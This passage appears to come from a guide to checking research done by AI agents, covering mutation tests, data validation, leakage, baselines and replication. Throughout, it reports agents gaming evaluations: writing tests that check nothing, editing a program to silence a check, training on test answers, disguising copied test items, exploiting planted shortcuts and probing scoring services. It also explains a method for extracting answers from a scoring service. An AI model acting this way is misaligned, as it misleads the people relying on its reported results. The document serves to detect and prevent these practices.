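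Suppose the corrected deception function has three tests. The first uses four readable verdicts, the second adds an unreadable one and the third uses an empty list.

| Change to the code | Four readable verdicts | One unreadable verdict added | Empty list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the labels DECEPTIVE and HONEST | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Divide by all verdicts instead of the readable ones | Passes | Fails | Passes |
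| Replace `readable > 0` with `readable >= 0` | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Replace `readable > 0` with `readable != 0` | Passes | Passes | Passes |

An agent that wrote only the first test might conclude from its passing that the function works. But the second mutant, which restores the original error, would survive that test. A checker who saw this would know to add a case with an unreadable verdict. The fourth mutant is an "equivalent mutant": it makes no difference because the number of readable verdicts is never negative. Barnes notes that equivalent mutants make the results ambiguous, since someone has to work out whether a surviving mutant reveals a gap or is harmless.

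Barnes considers mutation testing especially important when one agent writes both the code and the tests, then judges whether the tests are good enough. In an example from the field report, an agent building a data compression library repeatedly wrote simplified, incorrect methods, along with tests that passed and looked plausible but were invalid. The developer found the problems by reading the code at every step. Mutation testing could have exposed at least some of those tests, and it would expose a test script that checks nothing, because every mutant would survive.

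It can't detect a misunderstanthat the code and the tests share. If the agent believes that unreadable verdicts count as honest, it will write a test that expects 0.20 for the five-verdict list. The original function passes that test and altered versions fail it, so the tests look strong. Someone other than the agent should therefore decide the expected values, ideally from the written definition and before seeing the code. For the deception metric, this means working out the values for a handful of short lists by hand, which takes a few minutes.

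Agents can do most of the remaining work. Free programs such as mutmut and cosmic-ray generate mutants, and Barnes cites a recent analysis which found that language models imitate real bugs better than these traditional techniques do. The slowest part is rerunning the tests for every mutant. That takes seconds for a scoring function but could take days for code that trains a model, so it makes sense to start with the metric. People should also check a failing test before they let an agent act on it. In one project that Li and colleagues describe, a faulty check raised a false alarm, and the agent changed the program instead of the check.

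## How do you catch bad data and leakage?

A scoring function can pass every unit test and still return the wrong rate because its input data are wrong. Suppose the agent in the deception experiment adds a topic to each of the 500 test items by joining them to a second file. In that file, 20 items have a misspelled identifier, so the join drops them. Another 20 appear under two topics, so the join includes them twice. The code runs without an error and the result has 500 rows, but it contains only 480 different items, 20 of which are counted twice.

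### Expectations at every step

Data validation means writing down what the data should look like and having a program check this whenever a step changes the data. *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Breck et al., 2019) describes a system that hundreds of teams at Google used to check several petabytes of data a day. One difficulty was that machine learning pipelines tend to keep running when the data take an unexpected form, because a training program will usually learn from whatever numbers it gets.

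The list of expectations is called a schema. For the deception test items, it might look like this:

| What to check | Expectation | Fault it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Columns and types | An identifier, a topic and two questions, all text | The agent loaded the wrong file |
| Ranges | Each question has 5 to 300 words | Cut-off text, or an error page saved as a question |
| Missing values | None | A download failed partway |
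| Duplicates | 500 different identifiers and 500 different questions | A join repeated some items |
| Class balance | 100 items for each of five topics | A filter removed most of one topic |
| Row counts | 500 before and after the join | A join or filter lost items |

Checking only the row count would miss the faulty join, but counting distinct identifiers would expose it. Checking after every step also shows which step introduced the fault. A failed check should stop the pipeline, because an agent can easily ignore a warning in a log.

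TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library, includes a tool that drafts a schema from the data. This saves work, but a schema drafted from faulty data may record the fault as normal, so somebody should read it before the agent relies on it.

### When the labels are wrong

These checks can't detect a value that has the right form but is false, such as a wrong answer in an answer key. FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult math problems from the research organization Epoch AI, had many such errors even though expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI released a revised version on June 12, after a human review. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that the revision addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135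 of the original 350 and removing 12.

Reviewing every label takes a lot of work, but a random sample can estimate how many are wrong. For the deception experiment, a checker could draw 100 of the judge's 500 verdicts at random, label those replies by hand without seeing the verdicts, and then compare. If 3 differ, the estimated error rate is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.6% to 8.5%. If the true rate were 0.6%, a sample of 100 would have only a 2.5% chance of containing three or more errors, and if it were 8.5%, the same chance of containing three or fewer. The common approximation, 3% ± 1.96 × √(0.03 × 0.97/100), gives −0.3% to 6.3%, but an error rate can't be negative, and the upper limit is too low.

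So between about 3 and 43 of the 500 verdicts could be wrong. The true range is a little narrower, because the sample covers a fifth of the set. If all 43 were deceptive replies that the judge had missed, the trained model's rate would be 103/500, or about 21%, which is still well below 30%. A sample of 100 is therefore enough to support the claim that the rate fell substantially, provided the 30% is about right, but it would not be enough to support a claim of a two-point fall.

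The sample has to be random. Checking only suspicious items finds more errors per hour, but it is little help in estimating the error rate in the rest.

### How test answers leak

Leakage occurs when information about the test answers reaches the model or influences which model the researcher chooses. It usually makes results look better than they are. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) collected reviews from 17 fields that together found leakage in 294 papers. By May 2024, their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. These counts include only known cases, so they don't show what share of papers have leakage.

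Kapoor and Narayanan also re-examined research on predicting civil wars. Every paper they reviewed that claimed complex models beat logistic regression, a much older and simpler method, had leakage. Once they corrected it, the complex models did not do substantively better. According to the study's 2022 preprint, nobody could have found these errors by reading the papers.

Each route needs its own check:

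| Route | Check | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|
| The same item is in the training and test data | Compare the text, ignoring case and punctuation | Reworded or translated items |
| The training data contain near-duplicates of test items | Search for shared phrases and similar meanings | Related items with different wording |
| Training and test items share a source, such as a patient | Put everything from one source on the same side of the split | Connections that nobody recorded |
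| A feature encodes the answer | Ask when each value becomes known; train a model on each feature alone | Features that reveal the answer only in combination |
| A preparation step learns from the test data | Follow the test data through the code | Steps the agent ran but did not save |
| The agent picks a method by its test score | Count the scored attempts; score the winner once on fresh items | Attempts outside the log |
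| The agent downloads the benchmark | Log network access; search the code for the dataset | Copies under another name |

Text searches for leaks can produce many false alarms. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a deliberately sensitive search of agents' files and logs gave 348 hits across seven tasks, and a human reader found no real leak. Some hits were for the phrase "ground truth", which agents had used for test cases they made up themselves.

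Excluding test material by name is unreliable too. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (2026) gives the example of a math competition with two editions. Blocking the first edition by name would still let an agent read the second, where one gold-medal entry reuses code from the first edition's winner.

Finding a feature that encodes the answer takes knowledge of the subject. Kapoor and Narayanan mention a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for it. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, had agents predict which US flights would leave late. The data included each flight's actual departure time, mislabeled in the task description as the scheduled time. Every value has the right type and range, so data validation would not catch the mistake. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka say comparisons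 between runs remain fair because every agent had the same data, but the scores don't show how predictable delays are.

Answers can also reach a model before the experiment begins. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 benchmarks and found that some base models, which companies release for others to train further, could reproduce complete test questions and answers. One quick check is to give a model only an item's identifier and ask for the answer. In *Sifting the Noise* (2026), three models saw only a filename and had to say whether the code was vulnerable. They got 50–52% right, which is about chance. But a model might remember the code and not its filename, and Ding and colleagues describe memorization tests in general as noisy and contested. Testing on new items is a stronger check. Ding and colleagues cite a faithful re-creation of one benchmark on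 which accuracy dropped by up to 8%.

### Leakage by agents

Leakage is a particular problem in agent-run work because people tend to look at the best of many results, and leaked answers raise a result to the top. In one set of 312 runs by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, only ten broke the data rules, for example by training on the labeled evaluation file, but those ten included the seven highest scores. Excluding all ten lowered the best score from 0.829 to 0.770, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

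*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern by reading the code that Meta's research agent wrote. The agent beat the best published result on 11 of 20 tasks, but five of those results raised concerns. On FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports, it downloaded the original answers, built a lookup table and scored 100%, compared with a previous best of 78%. On another task, it trained on a public "validation" split that the benchmark used as its test set. The other three cases are weaker. In one, the agent started from a model that had probably seen the test problems. In two, it chose models already trained on a similar task, which many researchers would consider normal practice.

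Some leaks may be accidents. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten hours to train a small language model for a particular benchmark and forbade them to train on test data. One benchmark had a public subset called "train" that contained the evaluation data, and one agent repeatedly trained on it. Other leaks look more deliberate. An agent copied test problems into its training data and added "_custom" to the function names, which could defeat a simple text search. The language model that audited the newly evaluated agents raised 23 flags for contamination, though Rank and colleagues caution that it may have raised some flags wrongly and missed some real cases.

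Telling agents to avoid leakage seems to help only a little. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) planted shortcuts in the data for three artificial tasks. Language model judges found that agents exploited the shortcuts in 60% of runs with ordinary instructions and 54% with an explicit warning. The rate was highest, at 82.5%, on a task where the same sources (such as users or devices) appeared in both the training and test data, so agents could look up a source's earlier values. Whether this is cheating depends on the claim. It would be a sensible way to make predictions about known users, but a good score wouldn't show that the method works for new ones. Agents that had received the warning had less excuse, because it mentioned this kind of overlap.

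### Forty test items in the training data

Suppose a checker compares the files from the deception experiment and finds that 40 of the 500 test items are also in the agent's training data. If the agent kept the label for each item, the checker can remove the 40 from both models' results and recompute the rates on the other 460:

| Deceptive answers on the 460 items, before and after training | Fall | What it would mean |
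|---|---|---|
| 138 and 60 (30% to 13%) | 17 points | The 40 items barely affected the result |
| 110 and 60 (24% to 13%) | 11 points | The 40 items exaggerated the improvement |
| 138 and 30 (30% to 7%) | 23 points | The trained model deceives more often on items it trained on, so the training data may contain bad answers |

The fall of 11 points is the worst case, which would occur only if the untrained model had been deceptive on all 40 items and the trained model on none. Removing the 40 items therefore cannot eliminate the improvement.

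Qin and colleagues apply a harsher rule that gives leaked items no credit, which lowered some models' scores substantially and changed their ranking. Here, that would mean counting all 40 leaked items as deceptive for the trained model. If it had answered them all honestly, its deception rate would rise to 100/500, or 20%. This is a useful upper bound but too pessimistic as an estimate, since the model would probably have answered some of them honestly without the leak.

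Forty exact copies also suggest that the agent took its training data from the same source as the test items. Suppose a wider search finds that 200 test items are closely related to training items, and that on the other 300 the number of deceptive answers fell only from 70 to 60. That is a fall from 23% to 20%, about one standard error, so most of the reported improvement would come from the 200 related items. Removing the related items from the training data, retraining and testing on all 500 is better than recomputing the old result, which can't undo what the model learned from the leaked items.

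### Who should hold the test set

The agent should not have access to the test answers. In AIRA2, Hambardzumyan and colleagues split the labeled data into three parts. The agent trains on 80%. A separate program scores each attempt on a hidden 10% and returns only the score. Another hidden 10% is used to choose the winning attempt, and the original test set is kept for the final result.

Without this arrangement, the agent scored its own work on splits it chose, and its average rank among human competitors after 24 hours was 13 to 15 percentile points lower (the paper's text and results table differ slightly). Choosing the winner on the part that guided the search worked almost as well as using the untouched part. This suggests that most of the benefit came from consistent scoring, and that reusing the hidden items did little harm in this case.

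Access to test scores can do more harm if an agent tries to exploit them, as some did in the study by Wen and colleagues. Suppose a test has 500 yes-or-no questions and the service returns exact scores. An agent that changes one answer can tell from the new score whether the change was right. Rounding the scores would hide this, but the agent could instead submit 101 sets of random guesses, reverse the answers in every set that scores below 50%, and take a majority vote on each question. A random set's score differs from 50% by an average of √(1/(2π × 500)), or about 1.8 points. After the reversals, the sets average about 51.8% correct, and the majority vote is right on about 64% of the questions. The agent knows nothing about the subject and would score about 50% on new questions.

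With five submissions, the same trick would reach only about 53%. A scoring service should therefore limit submissions, log each one, and keep a final set of items that it scores only once.

Hiding the answers doesn't help if the agent can find them elsewhere. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) concludes that web-based agents score high partly because they find answers online during the test, and recommends giving all agents the same closed collection of documents. Who else has access to a benchmark also matters. Epoch AI keeps most of FrontierMath private, but OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to a subset of it. Readers comparing OpenAI's scores with those of other companies should know about this access, though it isn't evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems.

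A hidden test set can also fail to reveal a broken rule. In the flight experiment, the agents' training data came from 2005, while the evaluation file and the hidden test set both came from 2006. Training on the evaluation file therefore improved the hidden score, even though no agent saw the hidden flights. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found the runs that did this by tracing how every delivered program used the evaluation labels and the data it was scoring. They then read each suspicious case and cleared seven.

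## Which baseline runs expose a false result?

The fall from 30% to 12% may have little to do with the agent's method, even if the scoring code is sound and the data is clean. Any training might make this model less deceptive, or the agent may have got lucky with a seed. A sanity-check baseline can reveal either problem, while unit tests and searches for duplicates can't. If the baseline's result differs from what the checker expected, that is a reason to distrust the pipeline.

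| Extra run | Expected outcome | What a different outcome suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels: train a yes-or-no classifier on randomly reordered labels | About 50% correct on a balanced test | Test answers reach the model |
| Constant predictor: reply "I can't help with that" to all 500 items | A poor score, since the replies are useless | The metric rewards refusals |
| Simple method: tell the untrained model to be honest | A deception rate well above 12% | The new training adds little |
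| Same model twice: score the untrained model again under another name | About 30% both times | The score depends on something other than the model |
| Placebo: repeat the training with irrelevant data | About 30% | Training of any kind lowers the rate |
| Planted effect: replace 50 of the 150 deceptive replies with honest ones | About 20% | The pipeline misses real changes |

These values are approximate. If the untrained model answers the same 500 items twice, the two rates will differ by chance, and the standard error of that difference is at most √(2 × 0.30 × 0.70/500), or 2.9 points. A 10-point gap therefore needs an explanation, but a 3-point gap does not.

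Scoring the same thing twice also shows how large an improvement must be to be worth reporting. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, two AI reviewers each scored every final paper twice on a scale of 1 to 10. On average, one reviewer's two scores for the same paper differed by 0.4 points and the other's by 0.6. Chen and colleagues removed parts of their research system one at a time. Without the shared forum, the score fell from 23.3% to 17.1%, and without the literature review it fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. If the two starting figures come from the same full system, the gap between them is about as large as the forum's apparent effect. Each condition was run only once, and Chen and colleagues call the result only suggestive.

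### Shuffled labels and random networks

On a balanced test of 500 yes-or-no items, a classifier trained on shuffled labels should score between about 46% and 54% in 95% of cases. The checker should shuffle the labels of the whole dataset before the pipeline's first step. If the agent then includes the test rows when it picks the 20 most predictive of 10,000 features, some features will match the shuffled test labels by luck, and the score will rise above chance, exposing the leak. If the checker shuffled the labels only after the agent had picked the features, the score would stay near chance and the leak would be missed.

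The test does not detect a feature that encodes the answer, such as the drugs in the blood pressure study. Shuffling breaks the link between the drugs and the diagnosis, so the score falls to chance as it should, even though the original result is misleading.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) made random controls well known in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly led a model to its answer. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps from a trained model with maps from the same network with random weights and from a network trained on shuffled labels. Maps that explain what the model has learned should change in both cases. Two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, gave nearly the same maps even when the weights were random. Their maps resembled the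 output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. Simple gradients and GradCAM passed the tests.

More recent work applies the same idea to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE represents a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary, and researchers hope each feature corresponds to a concept. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that SAEs fitted to language models with random weights can score close to SAEs fitted to trained models on automated interpretability metrics.

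*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) kept the language model intact and restricted the SAE instead, holding some of its parts at or near random values. The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts in the model's answers.

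These figures make the comparison look more damning than it is. The closest matches in editing came from a version whose feature directions could move during training as long as they kept a cosine similarity of 0.8 with their random starting points. Such a direction can have a learned component of length 0.6, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. When parts were completely frozen, editing scores fell to about 0.57–0.63. Concept detection held up better, at 0.65–0.70 against 0.70 in one setting. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary, because among tens of thousands of features, a few will match any concept by chance. They describe their findings as a criticism of the metrics rather than a verdict against SAEs.

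Better metrics seem possible. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with an untrained one and with random activations. The untrained SAE scored higher than the trained ones on one existing metric, but the paper's own metrics clearly separated the trained SAEs from the untrained one.

### A simple method, properly tuned

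A new method can look good because its competitor is badly set up. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020), Musgrave, Belongie and Lim re-tested methods that teach a network to place similar images close together. Many papers had claimed to more than double the performance of the contrastive loss, a method from 2006. But some of the low scores they cited for older methods seem to come from a 2016 paper that used only a tiny fraction of the available image pairs. That paper also tested another classic method, the triplet loss, with a key parameter set to 1, when the best value is around 0.1. Most later papers copied the scores without running the old methods.

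Musgrave and colleagues gave every method the same network and 50-step search for good settings, then averaged 10 training runs. On a dataset of bird photographs, the contrastive loss found a correct nearest match 68.1% of the time, the highest of all 14 methods. On the other two datasets, the best newer method beat it by 3 to 4 points. The field had made some progress, but much less than the papers claimed.

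They also showed why an untrained model is worth scoring. On a popular clustering metric with a maximum of 100, untrained networks scored 14 to 24 on two datasets with about 200 classes each, but 73 to 81 on a third with about 20,000. A reader who didn't know this might mistake a score of 80 on the third dataset for a success.

A constant predictor can be equally revealing. In one agent-run project from *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, the agent estimated yearly changes in the diversity of Swiss crops. Returning to the same locations each year gave much smaller errors than choosing new ones. But, as the final paper reported, a predictor that always answered "no change" had even smaller errors, however many locations the agent checked.

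For a language model, the simplest baseline is often a better prompt. In a critique of claims about training models to reason, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that training should at least beat showing the untrained model a few worked examples, which requires no training. In the deception experiment, an instruction such as "Stay truthful even if the user pressures you" might lower the deception rate from 30% to 14%. The agent's training would then have a much smaller advantage than its report implies.

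### When irrelevant data do most of the work

Suppose the agent repeats the training with examples about cooking, keeping the number and length of the examples, the settings and the seed the same. The deception rate falls from 30% to 16%.

So 14 of the 18 points in the report appear without any training on honesty, and only 4 can be attributed to the new method. The 14 points are more than five standard errors, so sampling noise probably doesn't explain them. The cooking data may have made the model less sensitive to pressure, which would be a real improvement but not one caused by the agent's method. Or the training may have made replies so short that the judge can no longer recognize deception. Reading a few dozen replies would help distinguish the two. The cooking placebo may also teach some honesty, since its answers are honest. In that case, the 4 points would understate the effect of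 the agent's data.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts many problems and a program rewards correct answers. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, assigned the rewards by coin toss instead. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards, so nearly three-quarters of the gain did not depend on the rewards being correct.

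Shao and colleagues ran several more controls. When every reward was zero, the training rule could make no updates, so the model did not change. On AIME 2025, a competition whose questions are newer than the models' training data, correct rewards had a clear advantage, while the alternative rewards changed the score by only −0.4 to 4.5 points. Random rewards mostly had no effect on Llama and OLMo models or made them worse. Two published training methods that worked on Qwen models also often failed on the others.

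Researchers disagree about the cause:

- Shao and colleagues point to a rule that limits how much one update can change the model. They argue that it strengthens habits the model already has, such as reasoning in Python code. Qwen's answers were right 60.9% of the time when they contained code and 28.0% when they didn't, and the share with code rose from 65% to over 90% during training.
- Others suspect that Qwen had seen the test. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), it could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from their first 60%, while a Llama model managed 3.8%.
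- A further study covered by the review finds the effect of the update rule too small to explain the gains, and reports gains on models other than Qwen.
- Part of the gain may come from an unfair starting score. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the contrast between Qwen and Llama but concluded that the usual test format probably underestimates Qwen's accuracy before training.

*Checking the Checkers* considers the question open. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also describes conflicting results, including experiments in which random rewards made reasoning worse.

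*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes the experiment most similar to the one with the cooking data. It reports training an early version of an OLMo model with random rewards on meaningless strings of text. When an instruction to solve a math problem preceded each string, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Training on the strings alone produced a very different result, so the instruction seems to have brought out an ability the model already had. A placebo for the deception experiment should therefore have two versions, one with the agent's original instructions around the cooking examples and one without them.

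### Are four points more than noise?

The placebo gave 80 deceptive answers out of 500 and the new method gave 60. Treating the two sets of answers as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.16 × 0.84/500 + 0.12 × 0.88/500) ≈ 2.2 points

The 4-point difference is 1.8 standard errors, and its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.3 to 8.3 points. The new method may be better than the placebo, but these data don't establish that it is. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 4 points would require about 1,200 items for each model.

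Because both models answered the same items, a paired comparison, which ignores the items on which they agree, may give a clearer result. If 40 items were deceptive only after the placebo and 20 only after the new method, the difference of 20 would be 20/√(40 + 20), or 2.6 standard errors. If the counts were 70 and 50, the same difference would be 1.8 standard errors again. The agent can compute this from the stored labels without any new runs.

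Both calculations account for chance variation in the items and answers but not for the effect of the training seed. Suppose the deception rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points for each method. The standard error for one run of each then rises to roughly √(2.2² + 2² + 2²), or 3.6 points, so the 4-point difference could easily arise by chance. More test items would not reduce the variation between seeds, so the agent should train each version with several seeds and report the average and the spread.

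Reporting the best seed does the opposite. Suppose the new method is no better than the placebo, so its true average is 16%, and the agent reports its best run:

| Runs tried | Average advantage of the best run | Deception rate it would report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 standard deviations | 16% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 13.7% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 12.3% |
| 150 | 2.65 | 10.7% |

The best of 20 runs would almost match the reported 12%. If results follow a normal distribution, a single run has a 2% chance of reaching 12% or lower, but 20 runs have a 37% chance of producing at least one such result. The chance of a lucky result is also why some agents in the study by Chen and colleagues resubmitted unchanged methods. Retraining the best run with new seeds removes the advantage it gained by luck.

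The same inflation can occur within one run, such as when an agent saves 20 versions of a model during training and reports the best one's score on the test items. The inflation is smaller because the versions resemble each other. Musgrave and colleagues found that most metric learning papers reported the highest test accuracy from checks made at regular intervals during training.

### Planting an effect

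A planted effect tests whether the pipeline can detect a real effect, whereas the controls so far mostly check for success where there should be none. For the deception experiment, a person could write honest replies to replace 50 of the 150 that the judge flagged. The rate should then fall from 30% to about 20%. If it doesn't, the scoring script may be reading an old label file, or the judge may be reacting to the questions instead of the replies.

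Korznikov and colleagues planted 3,200 artificial features in simulated data and tried to recover them with four types of SAE. All four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, which would normally look like a good result. But three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, mainly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. In an easier version where all the features were equally common, the fourth type found 99.9% of them and the other three found almost none. Because the fourth type succeeded, the other failures in the easier version can't be blamed on impossible data.

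Planted effects are especially useful when an agent reports that something made no difference. In another project from *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, an agent found that correcting satellite data did not consistently improve the detection of changes in tree cover. A reviewer pointed out that the data had needed little correction, so the result was largely predictable. Adding an error of known size would have shown whether the correction could work.

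### Where these controls fall short

A baseline run checks only for the fault it was designed to reveal. For example, if training made the deception too subtle for the judge to detect, all six runs in the first table could give the expected values and the 12% would still be wrong.

A control's outcome can also depend on the data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the random-weight test on specially built tasks, where the correct map depended on which of several objects the model had learned to recognize. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the original test, passed this one. A failed check is therefore a reason to investigate, and does not always mean the method is useless.

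Agents may also put less work into a baseline than into their own method. If an agent adjusts its method 40 times and runs the honesty prompt once, the comparison partly measures the difference in effort. Chen and colleagues acknowledge a similar imbalance between their agents and human researchers. The researchers had up to eight hours to submit an idea and, unlike the agents, could not revise it after seeing a score. A fairer plan gives each method the same number of attempts and the same computing time, and fixes both before the first result.

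Finally, an agent can run a good control and leave it out of the abstract, as happened with the shuffled satellite data. The claim table can help prevent this if it lists every control's expected value, written down before the run, beside the actual value.

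## What does it show when a second agent reproduces a finding?

Suppose a second agent repeats the deception experiment. It retrains the model with a new seed but scores the result with the first agent's parser, which silently counts unreadable verdicts as honest. The judge returns 70 deceptive verdicts, 330 honest ones and 100 that the parser can't read. The parser divides 70 by 500 and prints 14%, and the second agent reports that it has reproduced the 12%.

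The new run is some evidence that the low rate did not depend on a lucky seed. But both runs' figures contain the same error. Leaving out the unreadable verdicts gives 15% for the first run and 17.5% for the second. If all 100 unreadable verdicts in the second run had been "deceptive", its rate would be 34%, higher than the untrained model's 30%.

### Which errors survive a match

How much a match shows depends on what the second agent took over from the first:

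| Type of repetition | What a match supports | What a mismatch may mean | Errors that can survive a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-run with the same seed | The code and data produce the reported number | Missing files, different software, or a number that no run produced | Every error in the code, the data or the conclusion |
| Re-run with new seeds | The result does not depend on one lucky run | The first run was lucky | The same, apart from luck in the seed |
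| Reimplementation | The written method is enough to get the result | A vague description, or a mistake in either version | Bad test items, wrong labels, a poorly defined metric |
| Replication on new data | The finding holds beyond the original items | Any of the above, or new items that differ in some relevant way | A metric that measures the wrong thing, a wrong explanation of the effect |

A single repetition can mix these types. The second agent above did new training but re-ran the old scoring code, so its matching result provides no evidence about the scoring. None of the four types would rule out a placebo effect, because irrelevant training data could lower the deception rate again on new items.

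### Five studies re-run by another model

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* shows that a successful re-run can leave questions open. A research agent running on an OpenAI model chose its own questions and wrote five papers. A reviewer agent running on Claude Opus 5.5, from a different model family, re-ran each study before the research agent revised the paper.

The project reports all five consecutive studies, not only the ones that went well. It changed the plan once, after seeing three results, by counting an earlier pilot as the first of the five and dropping the last planned study.

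The reviewer received a copy of each draft and its records. It ran the script that regenerates the numbers, checked that plans came before results, and searched for earlier work. This took 20 to 73 minutes per study, compared with 6.5 to 11.7 hours of active work by the research agent. The regenerated numbers matched those in all five first drafts. In one study, the regenerated paper matched the original byte for byte, and refitting the main model and six controls reproduced the saved predictions exactly.

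The reviewer gave every draft full marks for verifiability, then recommended major revisions to four of them and minor revisions to the fifth. Its leading objections concerned interpretation, and the only one it rated critical was that an abstract passed over the control with shuffled satellite data. Besides the predictable result on tree cover, it pointed out three other problems:

- In a study of weather forecasts, much of the result followed mathematically from the way the forecasts were built.
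- In the study of Swiss crops, the same farmers' declarations served both as the truth and as the labels for checking it.
- In a study of mapping wetlands, the abstract led with the largest of four estimates and omitted planned conditions that had given different results.

A checker who compared only the numbers would have approved all five drafts. The research agent fully accepted 29 of the reviewer's 40 findings and partly accepted the other 11, but nobody reviewed the final versions.

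The paper acknowledges that re-running the agent's own code is not an independent implementation, so a bug could have gone unnoticed. The perfect record is also partly due to the instructions, which required a script that regenerates everything. When Google's auditors re-ran code from AI Scientist v2, which by their account had no such requirement, they confirmed only 5 of 12 scores.

### A protocol for replication

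A reimplementation takes more work than a re-run but can expose errors in the code. For the deception experiment, it could go as follows:

1. **Choose the key findings.** The fall from 30% to 12% matters most, since readers will act on it.
2. **Fix the tolerance.** Write down how close the new result must be before anyone starts the second experiment.
3. **Hide the original code and result.** The second agent gets the written method and the original data, but no scripts, logs or report.
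4. **Let the second agent work from the written method.** It writes its own code and lists every choice that the description leaves open.
5. **Compare the results.** A program or a person applies the tolerance, since the second agent may misjudge its own success.
6. **Trace any difference to its cause.** Exchange one part of the two experiments at a time until the difference disappears.

The second agent should preferably not choose which findings to reproduce. In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, Hans and Bilionis (2026) tested agents that turn a paper's claims into a list of targets. According to *Replicating ML Papers with Agents*, a summary of the work, 12 runs on four papers matched all 158 targets. But repeated runs divided the same paper into different targets and varied in how closely they matched the published numbers.

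The tolerance has to allow for random variation from both the test items and the training seeds. If rates vary by 2 points between seeds, as in the placebo comparison, the difference between two rates near 12% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so a tolerance of two standard errors is 7 points.

That tolerance is fair, but it is also wide enough to hide the faulty parser. A second agent with a correct parser would get 17.5%, which is within 7 points of 12%. The remedy is to compare the steps that involve no randomness separately and require an exact match. Both parsers can read the same saved verdicts:

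| Source of the verdicts | First agent's parser | Second agent's parser |
|---|---|---|
| First training run | 60/500 = 12% | 60/400 = 15% |
| Second training run | 70/500 = 14% | 70/400 = 17.5% |

Changing the parser moves the rate by 3 to 3.5 points on identical verdicts, so chance cannot explain the difference. Changing the training run moves it by 2 to 2.5 points, which is well within the noise. The checker's next step is to compare the two parsers with the written method. If the method doesn't cover unreadable verdicts, it needs correcting too.

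Hiding the result matters because an agent that knows the answer can work toward it. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) removed one figure at a time from well-known papers and asked agents to recreate it. One figure showed that a network could learn to produce regular pulses. When training failed, an agent chose starting values and added training objectives that pushed the network toward that behavior, then picked a saved version that happened to show it. The agent couldn't see the figure, but it could read in the paper what the figure should show. So it seems sensible to ask the second agent how the method affects the deception rate, without mentioning that the rate is supposed to fall.

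### Twelve reasonable answers

Sometimes two agents disagree although neither has made a mistake. In *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) had agents try to reproduce a 2022 paper about old stars near the center of the Milky Way. Every attempt confirmed that stars with few heavy elements are concentrated toward the center. But the agents could not match the paper's value of about 2.70 kiloparsecs for how widely these stars are spread (one kiloparsec is about 3,260 light-years). When they followed the stated selection rule, they got nearly 30,000 stars, while the original analysis used 18,000 to 20,000.

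Wang and colleagues found three choices that the paper had not clearly settled: how to define the sample of stars (three options), how to treat the sky near the plane of the galaxy (two options), and whether to correct the parallaxes. Parallax is a star's apparent shift as the Earth moves around the Sun, and the space telescope Gaia measures it with a small systematic error. The correction of 0.02 milliarcseconds can noticeably change a star's calculated distance, because distance in kiloparsecs is 1 divided by parallax in milliarcseconds. A star with a measured parallax of 0.125 would be 8 kiloparsecs away without the correction and 1/0.145, or 6.9, with it.

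The team combined the options into 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 analyses and fixed this set before running any of them. All 12 ran successfully, and their estimates ranged from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs. Only one was about 2.70. An agent that chose any of the other 11 would have reported a failed reproduction, even though its choices were defensible.

The match is not conclusive either. Twelve values spread evenly over that range would be about 0.12 kiloparsecs apart, so almost any published figure within it would be within 0.06 of one of them. This match is probably more than luck, because the matching analysis used the parallax correction, which the original paper mentions. The agents had read about the correction but did not realize that it affected the calculation until they compared the 12 results.

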